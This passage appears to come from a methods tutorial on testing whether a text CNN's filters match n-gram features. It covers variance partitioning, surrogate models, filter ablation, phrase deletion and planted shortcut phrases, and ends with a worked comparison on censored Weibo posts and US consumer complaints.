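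These networks are all much larger than a text CNN with 16 filters, so their figures are a poor guide for one that small. The baseline has to come from retraining the CNN in question. Ayers and colleagues retrained theirs on 150 resampled sets of training documents to see how much its performance varied, and they could have compared the filters from those runs with little extra work.

Correlations between two filters are not directly comparable with correlations between a filter and a 3-gram. Two filters often fire at similar rates, so their correlation can be high, whereas a rare 3-gram can correlate only weakly with a filter that fires much more often. For a fairer comparison, the analyst can regress each filter on all the filters of a retrained CNN, then separately on the n-grams, and compare the held-out R² values. If the n-grams give 0.55 for one filter and the retrained CNN's filters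 give 0.60, the n-grams predict that filter almost as well as the retrained CNN does, and much of the remaining variance may be specific to one training run. If the retrained CNN's filters instead give 0.95, the CNN reliably learns something that the n-grams don't capture.

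## Comparing how well the two feature sets predict the outcome

A filter and an n-gram can correlate strongly even if neither predicts the outcome well. Measuring how well each feature set predicts the outcome shows how much useful information it contains, and measuring how well the two predict it together shows how much of that information overlaps. These scores don't describe how the CNN uses its filters, so the analyst also needs to test whether an n-gram model can reproduce the CNN's predictions.

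### Adjusted R-squared

Ayers and colleagues set aside the weights that each model gave its features. For each feature set, they fit a new linear regression of the outcome, coded 0 or 1, on the features alone. They then compared the regressions' R², which here measures fit to the outcome rather than to a filter's activation. Because both feature sets go through the same kind of regression, a difference in R² comes from the features.

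As the earlier example of 500 random variables showed, even noise raises R² on the documents used for fitting. Adjusted R² corrects for this:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − m − 1)

where n is the number of documents and m the number of features. With 1,000 documents and 12 filters, an R² of 0.40 becomes 0.39. With 500 n-grams, an R² of 0.60 becomes 0.20. Legendre (2008), in *Studying beta diversity*, a guide to these methods for ecologists, explains that the adjusted value is about zero when the features explain no more than random numbers would, and that analysts read negative values as zero.

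Adjusted R² corrects for the number of coefficients, m, but not for any earlier search for features, such as picking the best 16 of 5,000 3-grams. Ayers and colleagues avoid this problem by learning the filters and selecting the 3-grams on training documents, then calculating adjusted R² on test documents.

The new regression can also weight the filters very differently from the CNN. In the complaints model, the filters labelled "credit disputes" and "banking processes" have output weights of 0.77 and 0.75 but regression coefficients of 0.01 and 0.32. Adjusted R² therefore measures the information available in the filters, regardless of how well the CNN uses it.

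### Held-out error and unbalanced outcomes

Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the outcome and the prediction:

MSE = (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

For this measure, Ayers and colleagues fit the regression on the training documents and apply it to the test documents, so both the features and the coefficients have to generalize. But the filters were also learned from the training documents, so their activations predict the outcome better there than elsewhere, which can make the coefficients too large. Fitting the regression on a third set of documents solves this problem.

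An MSE is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a share π of documents has outcome 1, predicting π for every document gives an MSE of π(1 − π), which is 0.25 for a balanced outcome and 0.19 if π is a quarter. Dividing the model's MSE by this baseline and subtracting the result from 1 gives a held-out R².

Other information may already predict some of what the text predicts. Pryzant, Shen and colleagues (2018) studied 189,486 complaints to the same US bureau in *Deconfounded Lexicon Induction for Interpretable Social Science*. They first predicted a timely response from the financial product and the type of issue, then measured how much a list of words reduced the held-out error. If mortgage lenders reply faster than debt collectors, a CNN filter for mortgages and the 2-gram "home loan" will both predict timely replies, but this method does not count that difference between products toward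 either feature's score.

Accuracy is a poor measure when one outcome is much more common. A quarter of the complaints in Ayers and colleagues' sample had late responses, so always predicting "timely" would be about 75% accurate, and their CNN reached 76%. Precision, recall and F1 are more informative:

- precision = correctly flagged documents / all flagged documents
- recall = correctly flagged documents / all documents that should be flagged
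- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 250 of 1,000 complaints had late responses, and a model flags 80 complaints as late, 50 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 77%, but its precision is 0.63, its recall 0.20 and its F1 0.30. Treating "timely" as the class to flag gives an F1 of 0.86. The average of the two F1 scores, called macro-F1, is 0.58.

Precision also depends on how common the outcome is. Ayers and colleagues used only some of the complaints with timely responses, to make the classes less imbalanced. If only 3% of complaints had late responses and the invented model made errors at the same rates, its precision would fall from 63% to 13%. A rebalanced sample is fine for comparing two feature sets, but it exaggerates how well either would work on all complaints.

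### Two bootstraps

A difference between two scores may be due to chance. An analyst can use the bootstrap to estimate how much a score varies. This involves drawing documents at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, recalculating the score, and repeating both steps many times. Ayers and colleagues used the bootstrap in two ways.

They recalculated the scores of the frozen, trained models on 1,000 resampled sets of documents. The spread shows how much the scores of this particular CNN and this particular list of 3-grams depend on which documents were in the data. The spread was wider in the 150 rounds of retraining mentioned earlier, where the filters and the selected 3-grams could also change. The tuned settings, such as window widths and penalties, stayed fixed during retraining, so the wider spread leaves out uncertainty about them.

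Which bootstrap to use depends on the claim. The frozen bootstrap is enough for a bank auditing a CNN it already uses, but a researcher who claims that CNNs in general find more predictive features than n-gram models needs the retrained bootstrap.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) show how much this choice can matter. They trained 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. They then compared two ways of reducing gender bias, with 25 models for each. The p-value for the difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the models and 0.053 when they resampled only the test items. When they resampled both, it was 0.132, so the seemingly clear difference could easily have been due to chance.

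Their method adapts easily to filters and n-grams. In each round, the analyst draws a CNN from a retrained set and a sample of test documents, scores both feature sets on those documents, and records the difference. Difficult documents tend to lower both scores, so the difference usually varies less than either score does. The intervals for the two scores can overlap even when one feature set scores higher in nearly every round.

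Models retrained on a bootstrap sample will tend to do slightly worse than the original, because the sample contains only about 63% of the distinct documents. Setting validation documents aside before resampling is also important, because copies of one document could otherwise end up in both the training and validation sets.

### Splitting the explained variance

Two feature sets can have similar scores while explaining different parts of the outcome. A third regression, on both sets together, shows how much they overlap. Here is an invented example with adjusted R² values:

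| Features in the regression | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|
| CNN features | 0.40 |
| n-grams | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.43 |

Subtraction gives the parts:

- CNN only: 0.43 − 0.30 = 0.13
- n-grams only: 0.43 − 0.40 = 0.03
- shared: 0.40 + 0.30 − 0.43 = 0.27

The remaining 0.57 is unexplained. The n-grams account for about two-thirds of what the CNN features explain, and adding them to the CNN features improves the prediction very little.

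Raw R² can distort this split when one set has more variables. vegandevs' *Partition the Variation of Community Matrix*, a manual page for ecology software, includes an example with mites from 70 soil cores, using 11 variables for the environment and 22 for location. With raw R², the part unique to location is 0.23 and the part unique to the environment is 0.14. With adjusted R², they are 0.10 and 0.09.

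Legendre notes that an analyst can test the unique parts for significance but not the shared part, because no regression estimates the shared part directly. The analyst can still get an interval for it by repeating all three regressions on bootstrap samples.

A shared part doesn't prove that the two models respond to the same text. In the invented reviews from earlier, a filter responded to completely different phrases from a common word. The two were independent within each class and correlated at 0.30 only through the outcome. The word alone has an R² of 0.36, the filter 0.25 and both together 0.47, so the shared part is still 0.14.

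The unique parts can be misleading too. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025), which compares neural networks with brain recordings, warns that correlated predictors can inflate the joint regression's R² through "suppression". Suppose a filter responds to two unrelated families of phrases that contribute equally to its variation, and only one family predicts the outcome. The filter's R² is 0.20. An n-gram that tracks the irrelevant family has an R² of 0 by itself, but the joint regression can use it to subtract that family's variation from the filter, raising R² to 0.40. The "n-grams only" part is then 0.20 and the shared part is −0.20, even though the n-gram contains no information about the outcome.

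A large CNN-only part, such as the 0.13 above, can have several causes, and the analyst can check each by changing one model and repeating the split:

- The baseline may be weak. The fuller regression recommended earlier, with n-grams of several lengths and a cross-validated penalty, should then remove most of the CNN-only part.
- The filters may respond to families of phrases. Adding one feature per family, such as "any phrase about an unreturned call", should then shrink the CNN-only part.
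- The filters may use context from outside the window. Retraining the CNN on static embeddings should then shrink the CNN-only part.

### Training the n-gram model to imitate the CNN

The sparse n-gram model learns from the true outcomes, so it picks out phrases that predict the outcome, and the CNN may rely on different ones. To find out whether n-grams can describe the CNN, the analyst can train a second sparse n-gram model on the CNN's predictions. This second model is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complex one.

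Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) used this design in *Distill-and-Compare* to audit risk scores. They trained one readable model on the scores and another of the same type on the true outcomes, using the same data and features, and compared the two. One score, from the Chicago Police Department, estimated a person's risk of involvement in a shooting. The department said the score used only eight of the 16 features in the data. The model trained on the scores gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex. The model trained on outcomes did use them, so anyone who took it as a description of the police score would have been wrong about those eight features.

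For a CNN and n-grams, the test works like this:

1. Run the CNN on documents from outside its training set. They don't need labels.
2. Fit an L1-penalised n-gram model to the CNN's total z, which contains more information than a yes-or-no prediction. Use the same vocabulary and feature budget as in the ordinary baseline.
3. On new documents, calculate the surrogate's fidelity. For classifiers, *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) defines this as the share of cases in which the surrogate and the original model predict the same class.
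4. Calculate fidelity again for only those documents on which the CNN and the ordinary baseline disagree.

Step 4 matters most, as these invented results show:

| Held-out documents | Number | Surrogate matches the CNN |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and ordinary baseline agree | 880 | 870 (99%) |
| CNN and ordinary baseline disagree | 120 | 60 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 930 (93%) |

The surrogate's fidelity to the CNN is 93%, but the ordinary baseline already agrees with the CNN on 88% of documents without being trained on its predictions. On the 120 documents where the CNN and the baseline disagree, the surrogate reproduces only half of the CNN's decisions. If a surrogate with a much larger vocabulary does no better, the CNN is probably using something that a weighted list of n-grams cannot represent.

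Fidelity can also be high because the CNN nearly always predicts the same class. If it predicts "timely" for 92% of complaints, a surrogate that always predicts "timely" has a fidelity of 92%. This is much less of a problem when there are many possible answers. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) found that n-gram rules agreed with a language model's most likely next token in 79% of cases on simple stories and 68% on Wikipedia. Always guessing the same token would rarely match the model's prediction on either.

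For two classes, macro-F1 against the network's own predictions is a better measure. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020) used it in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* to score rules that imitate a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. On hospital discharge notes, 825 rules based only on which phrases were present scored 61.7 out of 100. Another 16 rules scored 97.9, but they also used the importance of each phrase inside the network. Applying them to a new note requires running the network first, so the lower score is a fairer guide to what a plain phrase list can do.

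A surrogate can closely match a network's predictions and still miss what makes the network more accurate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, and a linear surrogate explained 92% of the variance in the network's predictions. The network explained 87% of the variance in the true costs and an ordinary linear model explained 78%, but the surrogate explained only 67%.

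Tan and colleagues suggest a test for information that the readable model lacks. Adapted to text, the test compares two errors for each document: how far the surrogate is from the CNN's prediction, and how far the ordinary baseline is from the true outcome. A positive correlation between these errors suggests that the CNN uses predictive information missing from the n-grams. In the original setting, the test indicated that a public dataset on COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, probably lacked important features that the score used.

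### Feature sets of different sizes

Comparing 16 filters with 5,000 n-grams largely compares their sizes. Pryzant and colleagues make this argument about lexicons, which are lists of words chosen to predict an outcome. They score a lexicon by the variance it explains beyond the non-text information. The entire text would always score highest, so they compare only lexicons of equal size. They tried 50, 150, 250 and 500 words and found similar results at each size.

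Adjusted R² corrects for the fit that extra features achieve by chance, but not for any real information they add, so 500 weakly predictive n-grams may well outscore 16 excellent filters. A more informative comparison ranks each set's features on the training documents and plots held-out R² for the best 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Extending the n-gram curve until it reaches the CNN's score shows how many n-grams are needed to predict equally well.

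Even with equal numbers of features, the CNN has an advantage, because each filter can draw on everything in BERT's vectors. Testing filters with random weights on the same vectors shows how much this contributes. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), which predicts brain activity from a language model's features, similarly compares its chosen features with equal numbers of random ones, drawn ten times. If 12 random filters explain 0.30 of the variance and 12 trained ones explain 0.40, most of the CNN's score comes from the embeddings.

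### Why equal accuracy says little about equal features

Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate on a two-class task can agree on every document, or disagree on up to 20% of them if they never make the same mistake. In *Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules*, Libovický (2019) trained CNNs on film reviews, listed the words that best fitted each filter, and trained a linear classifier on the presence of those words. With windows of up to five words, the CNN was 87.8% accurate and the word classifier 85.9%. Libovický concluded that the words could fully recover the CNN's performance. But with these accuracies, the two models could have disagreed on anywhere from 1.9% to 26.3% of the reviews, and the paper doesn't report how often they agreed. With one-word windows, the word classifier was more accurate than the CNN, at 86.2% against 83.4%, so the two cannot have made all the same decisions.

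Models with the same design can also differ in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. Sellam and colleagues tested their 25 BERT copies on linking pronouns to people in sentences about occupations. Every copy's accuracy was close to 62.6%, but the correlation between a model's gender bias and real employment statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

Even if the two models agreed on every held-out document, they could still be using different features. In the earlier example of a politician's name and title, a CNN that detects the name and a regression that uses the title will differ only on posts that contain one without the other, and the collection may not include any.

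## Testing a match by editing text and switching off filters

If no post in the collection contains the politician's name without the title, a researcher can delete the title from a post and run both models on the edited text. Correlations and R² can't replace this test because they are computed from documents in which the name and the title appear together. A filter label can't replace it either, because it doesn't show whether the filter affects the prediction.

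Even a very strong link between a phrase and the outcome doesn't show that a model uses the phrase. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction were ten times higher when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second "never" or "no". Neither model met their criterion for relying on this pattern.

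Two tests are needed to show that the CNN uses a phrase through a particular filter. The first is to edit the text and check whether the phrase activates the filter. The second is to switch the filter off and check whether the prediction changes.

### Switching off one filter

Ablation means holding part of a network at a fixed value and measuring how the predictions change. In a one-layer text CNN, the effect follows directly from the formula for z. For a filter with output weight v, pooled activation h and average pooled activation h̄:

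- setting the filter to zero changes z by −v × h
- setting it to its mean changes z by −v × (h − h̄)

Setting a filter to zero and setting it to its mean give totals that differ by v × h̄, the filter's output weight times its mean pooled activation. This difference is the same for every document, so it amounts to a change in the bias. It matters most for filters with a sigmoid, which never reach zero. Suppose such a filter has pooled activations between 0.60 and 0.64 and an output weight of 3. Setting it to zero lowers every total by at least 1.8, so the filter looks important even though it barely distinguishes one document from another. Setting it to its mean changes no total by more than 0.12. For a filter with a ReLU, zero is an ordinary value that occurs whenever no window scores above 0.

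*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the same objection to zero for language models, calling it an arbitrary value, and repeats its main experiments with the mean. In the image networks studied in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), however, the mean did more damage than zero. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) uses zero because its results were more variable with the mean. Both take seconds to calculate for a small CNN, so there is little reason to report only one.

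To switch off a filter, the analyst has to change its pooled activation directly. Setting a sigmoid filter's weights to zero leaves its bias c in place, so the filter still outputs σ(c) for every window. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a similar mistake in existing GPT-2 code that zeroed numbers already mixing the contributions of several components. The code's results correlated at only 0.057 with those of the correct method, and the two lists of the five most important components did not overlap.

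Accuracy is too coarse to measure the effect of switching off a filter, and the change in z on documents where the filter is active is more informative. If a ReLU filter is active in 2% of documents, setting it to zero can't change accuracy by more than two percentage points, however much those documents depend on it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing one unit from an image network did little harm to overall accuracy but could matter for a particular class.

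Near-duplicate filters can also hide each other's effects, a problem that *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises for ablations of single units. Suppose two such filters each add 1.0 to a complaint's total and everything else adds −0.5, so z is 1.5. Removing one filter lowers z to 0.5 and leaves the predicted class the same, but removing both lowers z to −0.5 and changes the class. Strongly correlated filters therefore need to be ablated together as well as separately.

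With two classes, switching off almost any active filter pushes predictions towards one of them, so the direction of the change is weak evidence. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) deals with this by also ablating 20 random sets of the same size, and further sets with similar activity. In a CNN with 12 filters, the analyst can ablate each one and check whether the matched filter has an unusually large effect on documents that contain the phrase.

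### FIND: people decide which filters to disable

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) combined filter labelling with ablation to repair text CNNs. They didn't compare the CNNs with an n-gram model, but their experiments are an early test of whether people can judge filters well enough to predict the effect of switching them off.

Their CNNs had 30 filters, ten for each window width of two, three and four words, and static word embeddings. The procedure had four steps:

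1. For each filter, collect the n-grams that max pooling selected from the training documents. Draw them as a word cloud, with larger type for higher activations.
2. Ask ten online workers which class the cloud supports, if any.
3. Disable filters whose clouds don't fit the class that their output weights favour.
4. Freeze the filters and retrain the last layer on the original training data.

The third step uses a mask:

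p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

Here f is the list of 30 pooled activations, W holds the output weights for each class, b holds the biases, and softmax extends the sigmoid to several classes. Q is a table of ones the same size as W, and ⊙ multiplies W and Q entry by entry. Setting a column of Q to zeros disconnects the corresponding filter from every class.

In the first experiment, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues ranked the filters by the workers' ratings and disabled them in groups of ten. They used only 500 training reviews for Yelp sentiment and 100 for Amazon product categories, so that some filters would be poor. The scores are macro-F1, averaged over three CNNs:

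| Filters disabled | Yelp sentiment | Amazon categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Best-rated ten | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Worst-rated ten | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| Best and middle | 0.599 | 0.556 |
| Best and worst | 0.678 | 0.669 |
| Middle and worst | 0.705 | 0.754 |

Disabling the best-rated filters hurt performance the most on both tasks, so the ratings were informative about the filters. The small gain on Yelp from disabling the ten worst-rated filters is less convincing, since scores varied by about 0.04 between training runs.

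The second experiment tested whether disabling filters could reduce gender bias. One set of CNNs classified short biographies as those of surgeons or nurses. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues measured how far the error rates for texts about men and about women differed from the overall rates, and added the two differences. Disabling about 11 filters based on the workers' answers reduced this sum from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives. Many of the remaining filters responded to phrases such as "she supervises nursing students", which mix gender with occupation. When one annotator disabled every filter with prominent gendered phrases, 12 on average, the sums fell further, to 0.118 and 0.085. Macro-F1 dropped only from 0.950 to 0.933.

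On abusive language, the workers' choices made the bias worse. The false-positive gap rose from 0.232 to 0.303, and the false-negative gap from 0.212 to 0.220. Filters that combined abuse with words for women had stayed enabled, and retraining may have given them more weight. The stricter annotator disabled 18 of the 30 filters, which reduced the gaps to 0.205 and 0.184 but lowered macro-F1 from 0.783 to 0.743.

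The third experiment tested CNNs on text from new sources. A CNN trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism had learned people's names, such as Keith and Schneider, as signs of atheism. Disabling about 14 filters lowered macro-F1 on the newsgroups from 0.853 to 0.828 but raised it on religious and atheist web pages from 0.731 to 0.799. For CNNs trained on clothing reviews, the workers rejected six filters, including one for "my … year old", which often appears in happy parents' reviews. Disabling them lowered macro-F1 on clothing reviews from 0.862 to 0.856 and raised it on music reviews from 0.695 to 0.701.

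Retraining the last layer helps with repairs but makes the scores harder to use as a test of a match. Once the other filters have new weights, a small drop in performance shows that they can replace the missing one, even if the original CNN relied on it heavily. An audit should therefore keep the original weights. The workers also judged whether a cloud was relevant to the task, not whether it described the filter correctly. A cloud full of names can accurately describe a filter that detects names, even if names are irrelevant to the task. A mask disables the whole filter, so any useful pattern it detects is lost along with the harmful one.

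### Deleting and replacing the phrase

One way to test whether a phrase activates a filter is to delete every occurrence from held-out documents that contain it and check whether the activation falls. If one occurrence remains, max pooling can pick it up and the activation won't fall. Deleting an equally long random run of words from the same documents serves as a control. A second test replaces the phrase in the original text with a paraphrase that has no weight in the n-gram model.

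Here are invented averages for complaints that contain "pay day loan". The phrase has a weight of 1.2 in the regression, and the matched filter has an output weight of 2.

| Text | Filter's pooled activation | CNN: z | n-gram model: z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Random words deleted | 0.88 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| "pay day loan" deleted | 0.20 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| "short-term cash advance" instead | 0.80 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

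Deleting the phrase lowers the filter's activation by 0.70, which lowers the CNN's total by 2 × 0.70 = 1.4. The total falls by 1.5, so this filter accounts for nearly all of the phrase's effect. The paraphrase removes the phrase's whole weight from the regression but hardly affects the filter. Both models use "pay day loan", but the filter also responds to other names for the same kind of loan.

Ravuru and Srivastava automated this kind of edit. One language model rewrote a text to remove a surface pattern without changing its correct label, a program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked the meaning. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as used if removing it clearly lowered the probability of the label associated with it. By this test, BERT used nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa used six.

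On film-review sentiment, BERT used none of the five testable word patterns in one dataset and none of the eight in another. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because the task is about sentiment words. BERT may still use these words. An edit that must keep a review positive can remove a word of praise only if the edited text is still positive, for example because it contains a synonym. If BERT's prediction then stays the same, BERT doesn't need the exact wording. A filter that detects a family of phrases would behave the same way.

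A phrase-family detector is a filter that responds to one group of closely related n-grams. Jacovi and colleagues found that some filters respond to several groups, and each of those groups needs its own tests. For a filter that affects the CNN's predictions, the tests should give the following results.

| Test | Plain n-gram detector | Phrase-family detector | Detector of something alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
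| Switch off the filter | Prediction changes | Prediction changes | Prediction changes |
| Delete the phrase | Activation falls | Activation falls unless a related phrase remains | Activation stays high |
| Use a paraphrase | Activation falls | Activation stays high | Activation stays high |
| Plant a phrase in the training data | Filter finds the exact phrase only | Filter also finds unplanted variants | Filter finds a planted companion without the phrase |

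Switching off the filter gives the same result in every column, so it can't establish a match by itself. Deletion shows whether the filter responds to the phrase or to its companion, and the paraphrase shows whether it responds to a single phrase or a family of phrases.

### Unnatural text

A common objection to deletion is that it produces text unlike anything the model saw in training, so the prediction may change for that reason alone. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a model assigns "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding marker lowers this to 0.890, which would suggest that the comma is evidence of a positive review. Replacing it with "a" barely changes the probability, to 0.977.

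Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make the objection more precise in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They accept that the edit caused the change in the model's output, since nothing else differed. But the model wasn't trained to handle such text, so its response depends partly on accidents such as the random starting weights. The result would therefore mislead people who read it as a description of what the model learned from data. They propose training on extra copies of the documents with most of the words removed, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. This suits a new model, but retraining an existing CNN would replace the network being audited.

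Replacing words with natural substitutes avoids retraining the model. Kim, Yi and colleagues try many replacements for a word and average the model's predictions, giving more weight to replacements that BERT considers likely in that position. Across 500 texts, words that people had marked as neutral got an average importance of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with simple erasure. For testing a match, however, likely replacements can be too similar to the original. If "awful" is the main replacement for "terrible", the test measures how the model responds to a paraphrase. Averaging the results over several neutral phrases of the same length and grammatical form as the original is safer.

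Deleting words and replacing them can give very different results. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the 20% of words that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts. They compared the result with 50 random selections of the same size. For one language model on a sentence-pair task, the explanation beat 86.4% of random selections under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. For another model, the figures were 77.3% and 77.5%. They recommend reporting both results and treating disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

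The objection is easier to check in a text CNN with static embeddings. Deleting a phrase from the middle of a document creates at most K − 1 new windows of width K, the ones that span the join. If none of them becomes the highest-scoring window for any filter, every pooled activation still comes from a window in the original document, so the unnatural join has no effect on the prediction. This check isn't enough with BERT's vectors, since a deletion can change the vector of every remaining token.

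### Planting a phrase

All these tests leave some doubt, because nobody knows beforehand which phrases the CNN uses. Planting a phrase in the training data removes much of that doubt. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) enlarged three datasets by 20% with copies of real texts, inserted made-up tokens into the copies and labelled each copy according to its tokens. They then trained one model on the enlarged data and one on the original.

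The models were checked on new texts in which only the plant predicted the label. Models trained with the plant were at least 99.7% accurate on these texts, while those trained without it were 50% accurate, which is chance. The models trained with the plant must therefore have been using it.

Bastings and colleagues used planted tokens to test methods that rank words by importance, and found that a method can recover a simple plant but do poorly on a harder one. For a network that reads text word by word, one method ranked a single planted token first every time. Its precision on long film reviews fell to 0.35 when the token determined the label only in combination with a second token.

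To check a comparison of filters and n-grams, the researcher retrains both models on the data with the planted phrase and repeats every step. The regression should give the phrase a large weight, and at least one filter should have it among its top phrases. People who don't know about the planted phrase should label that filter correctly, and the filter's correlation with the n-gram should be close to the ceiling. Deleting the phrase should lower both models' totals. If one of these steps fails, the method may also be causing any mismatch at the same step on the real data.

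Planting a cue in a small share of the training texts shows how sensitive each model is to it. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews, with one name for positive reviews and another for negative ones, and trained GPT-2 to classify them. With names in 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy fell by an average of 33 percentage points when a test review contained the name for the opposite class. With names in 1%, the model got all such reviews wrong. Switching off a few components that responded to the names cut the drop in accuracy from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than one point. Eshuijs and colleagues caution that later components can compensate for those switched off, which can't happen in a one-layer CNN with fixed weights.

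An L1-penalised regression may miss planted phrases this rare. In a balanced collection with λ = 10, a phrase found only in documents with outcome 1 must occur in more than about 20 of them to get a nonzero weight. Planting phrases at several frequencies shows how common a phrase must be before each model detects it.

Planted patterns can also test whether the comparison detects a real difference between the models. One such pattern has two ordinary words with a varying word between them. The two ordinary words appear in one order in texts with outcome 1 and in the reverse order in texts with outcome 0. A five-token filter can learn this pattern if all three words fit in its window. The regression learns almost nothing from it, because both words are equally common in each class and each exact 3-gram is rare. The filter's column in the correlation matrix should therefore be nearly empty,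 while swapping the two words should reverse the CNN's prediction. Ordinary words are preferable to made-up tokens, partly because pretrained embeddings have useful vectors for them and partly because nonsense can push filter activations beyond the range that natural phrases produce.

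## A full comparison on censored Weibo posts and consumer complaints

A researcher who plants a phrase in a dataset knows at least one feature that a good method should find. The first dataset in the study by Ayers and colleagues contains 28,386 posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, written early in the Covid-19 epidemic. Researchers know what a good method should find here too, without planting anything, because a blacklist of keywords determines which posts count as censored. The second dataset contains 6,848 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Companies responded to 5,136 of them on time and to 1,712 late, and nobody knows which features of a complaint, if any, affected whether the response was on time.

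On each dataset, Ayers and colleagues compared a CNN with 16 filters to two benchmarks, the sparse 3-gram model and a topic model, each limited to 16 features. They conclude that the CNN found a greater variety of features than either benchmark and that its features predicted the outcome at least as well. Their scores support the claim about prediction for these benchmarks, but the claim about variety depends heavily on how they set up the 3-gram model.

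### The topic model

Fong and Grimmer (2016), in *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*, developed the second benchmark, the supervised Indian buffet process, to find features of texts that affect readers. It gives each document K yes-or-no features, z₁ to z_K, called topics, and assumes that these topics produce both the words and the outcome:

word counts = z₁A₁ + z₂A₂ + … + z_K A_K + noise

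outcome = z₁β₁ + z₂β₂ + … + z_K β_K + noise

Each A is a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, so a single topic can raise the counts of "mortgage", "home" and "foreclosure" together. Each β is a topic's effect on the outcome. The software estimates everything at once, which favours topics that help explain both the words and the outcome. For new documents, it infers the topics from the words alone.

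Fong and Grimmer rejected two simpler options. Ordinary topic models divide a document into shares that add up to 1, so more of one topic always means less of another, and an analyst can't tell which change affected the reader. A lasso regression on single words avoids this problem, but they objected that the presence of one word is hard to interpret as a treatment. The same objection applies to a 3-gram, though less strongly.

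The model was tested on 1,246 Wikipedia biographies of candidates for the US Congress, which 1,886 people rated from 0 to 100. Half of the 5,303 ratings were used to find topics and the other half to estimate effects. Candidates lost support for being lawyers or career politicians and gained it for military service and advanced degrees.

Biographies suit this model because a military career affects the vocabulary of the whole text. A blacklisted keyword may occur once in a post without affecting the other words, so a topic built around it would explain very little of the word counts. After deleting stop words, Ayers and colleagues also restricted the topic model to common words, those that occurred at least 400 times in the posts or 300 times in the complaints. They tried six combinations of the model's two main settings. According to R Documentation's *Supervised Indian Buffet Process (sibp)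 for Discovering Treatments*, these settings control how common the topics are and how much word counts vary once the topics are fixed.

### Which censored phrases each method found

The CNN classified 87% of Weibo posts correctly. By Ayers and colleagues' count, its filters recovered at least five common censored phrases, the 3-gram model recovered three, and the topic model clearly recovered none. The table pairs each of the five phrases with a filter and the nearest 3-gram that the regression selected. Slashes separate the words of a 3-gram.

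| Censored phrase | Filter label | Filter's coefficient | Nearest selected 3-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan virus | Wuhan Institute of Virology, Wuhan virus | 0.23 | Wuhan / Virus / Institute |
| Profiting from national disasters | profiteering from national disasters | 0.23 | none |
| Provincial party secretary | party secretary | 0.26 | Hubei Provincial Party Committee / Secretary / Jiang Chaoliang |
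| Shincheonji Church | Shincheonji church | 0.07 | none |
| Jiang Chaoliang | Jiang Chaoliang | 0.11 | Hubei Provincial Party Committee / Secretary / Jiang Chaoliang |

The coefficients come from a linear regression of censorship on the filters' pooled activations in the test posts, and are averages over 1,000 bootstrap samples. All five bootstrap intervals are above zero. The one closest to zero, for the filter that responds to Shincheonji Church (a South Korean religious group), runs from 0.02 to 0.11.

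The five-to-three count is partly a matter of judgement. A more generous count might include another selected 3-gram, "Hubei / Vice Governor / Response", which also concerns a provincial official.

The CNN's 12 active filters cover fewer than 12 subjects. Four have labels about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and two have labels about profiting from disasters. The filter labelled "party secretary" is also partly about the institute. One of its top phrases is "Chen Quanjiao of the Poison Institute stated", where "Poison Institute" is a fragment of the Chinese abbreviation for the virology institute. This filter seems to respond to two families of phrases, a pattern Jacovi and colleagues also found, and its label describes only one. Two other active filters, "seasonal hope" and "pandemic onset", have negative coefficients, so they are associated with posts that escaped the blacklist.

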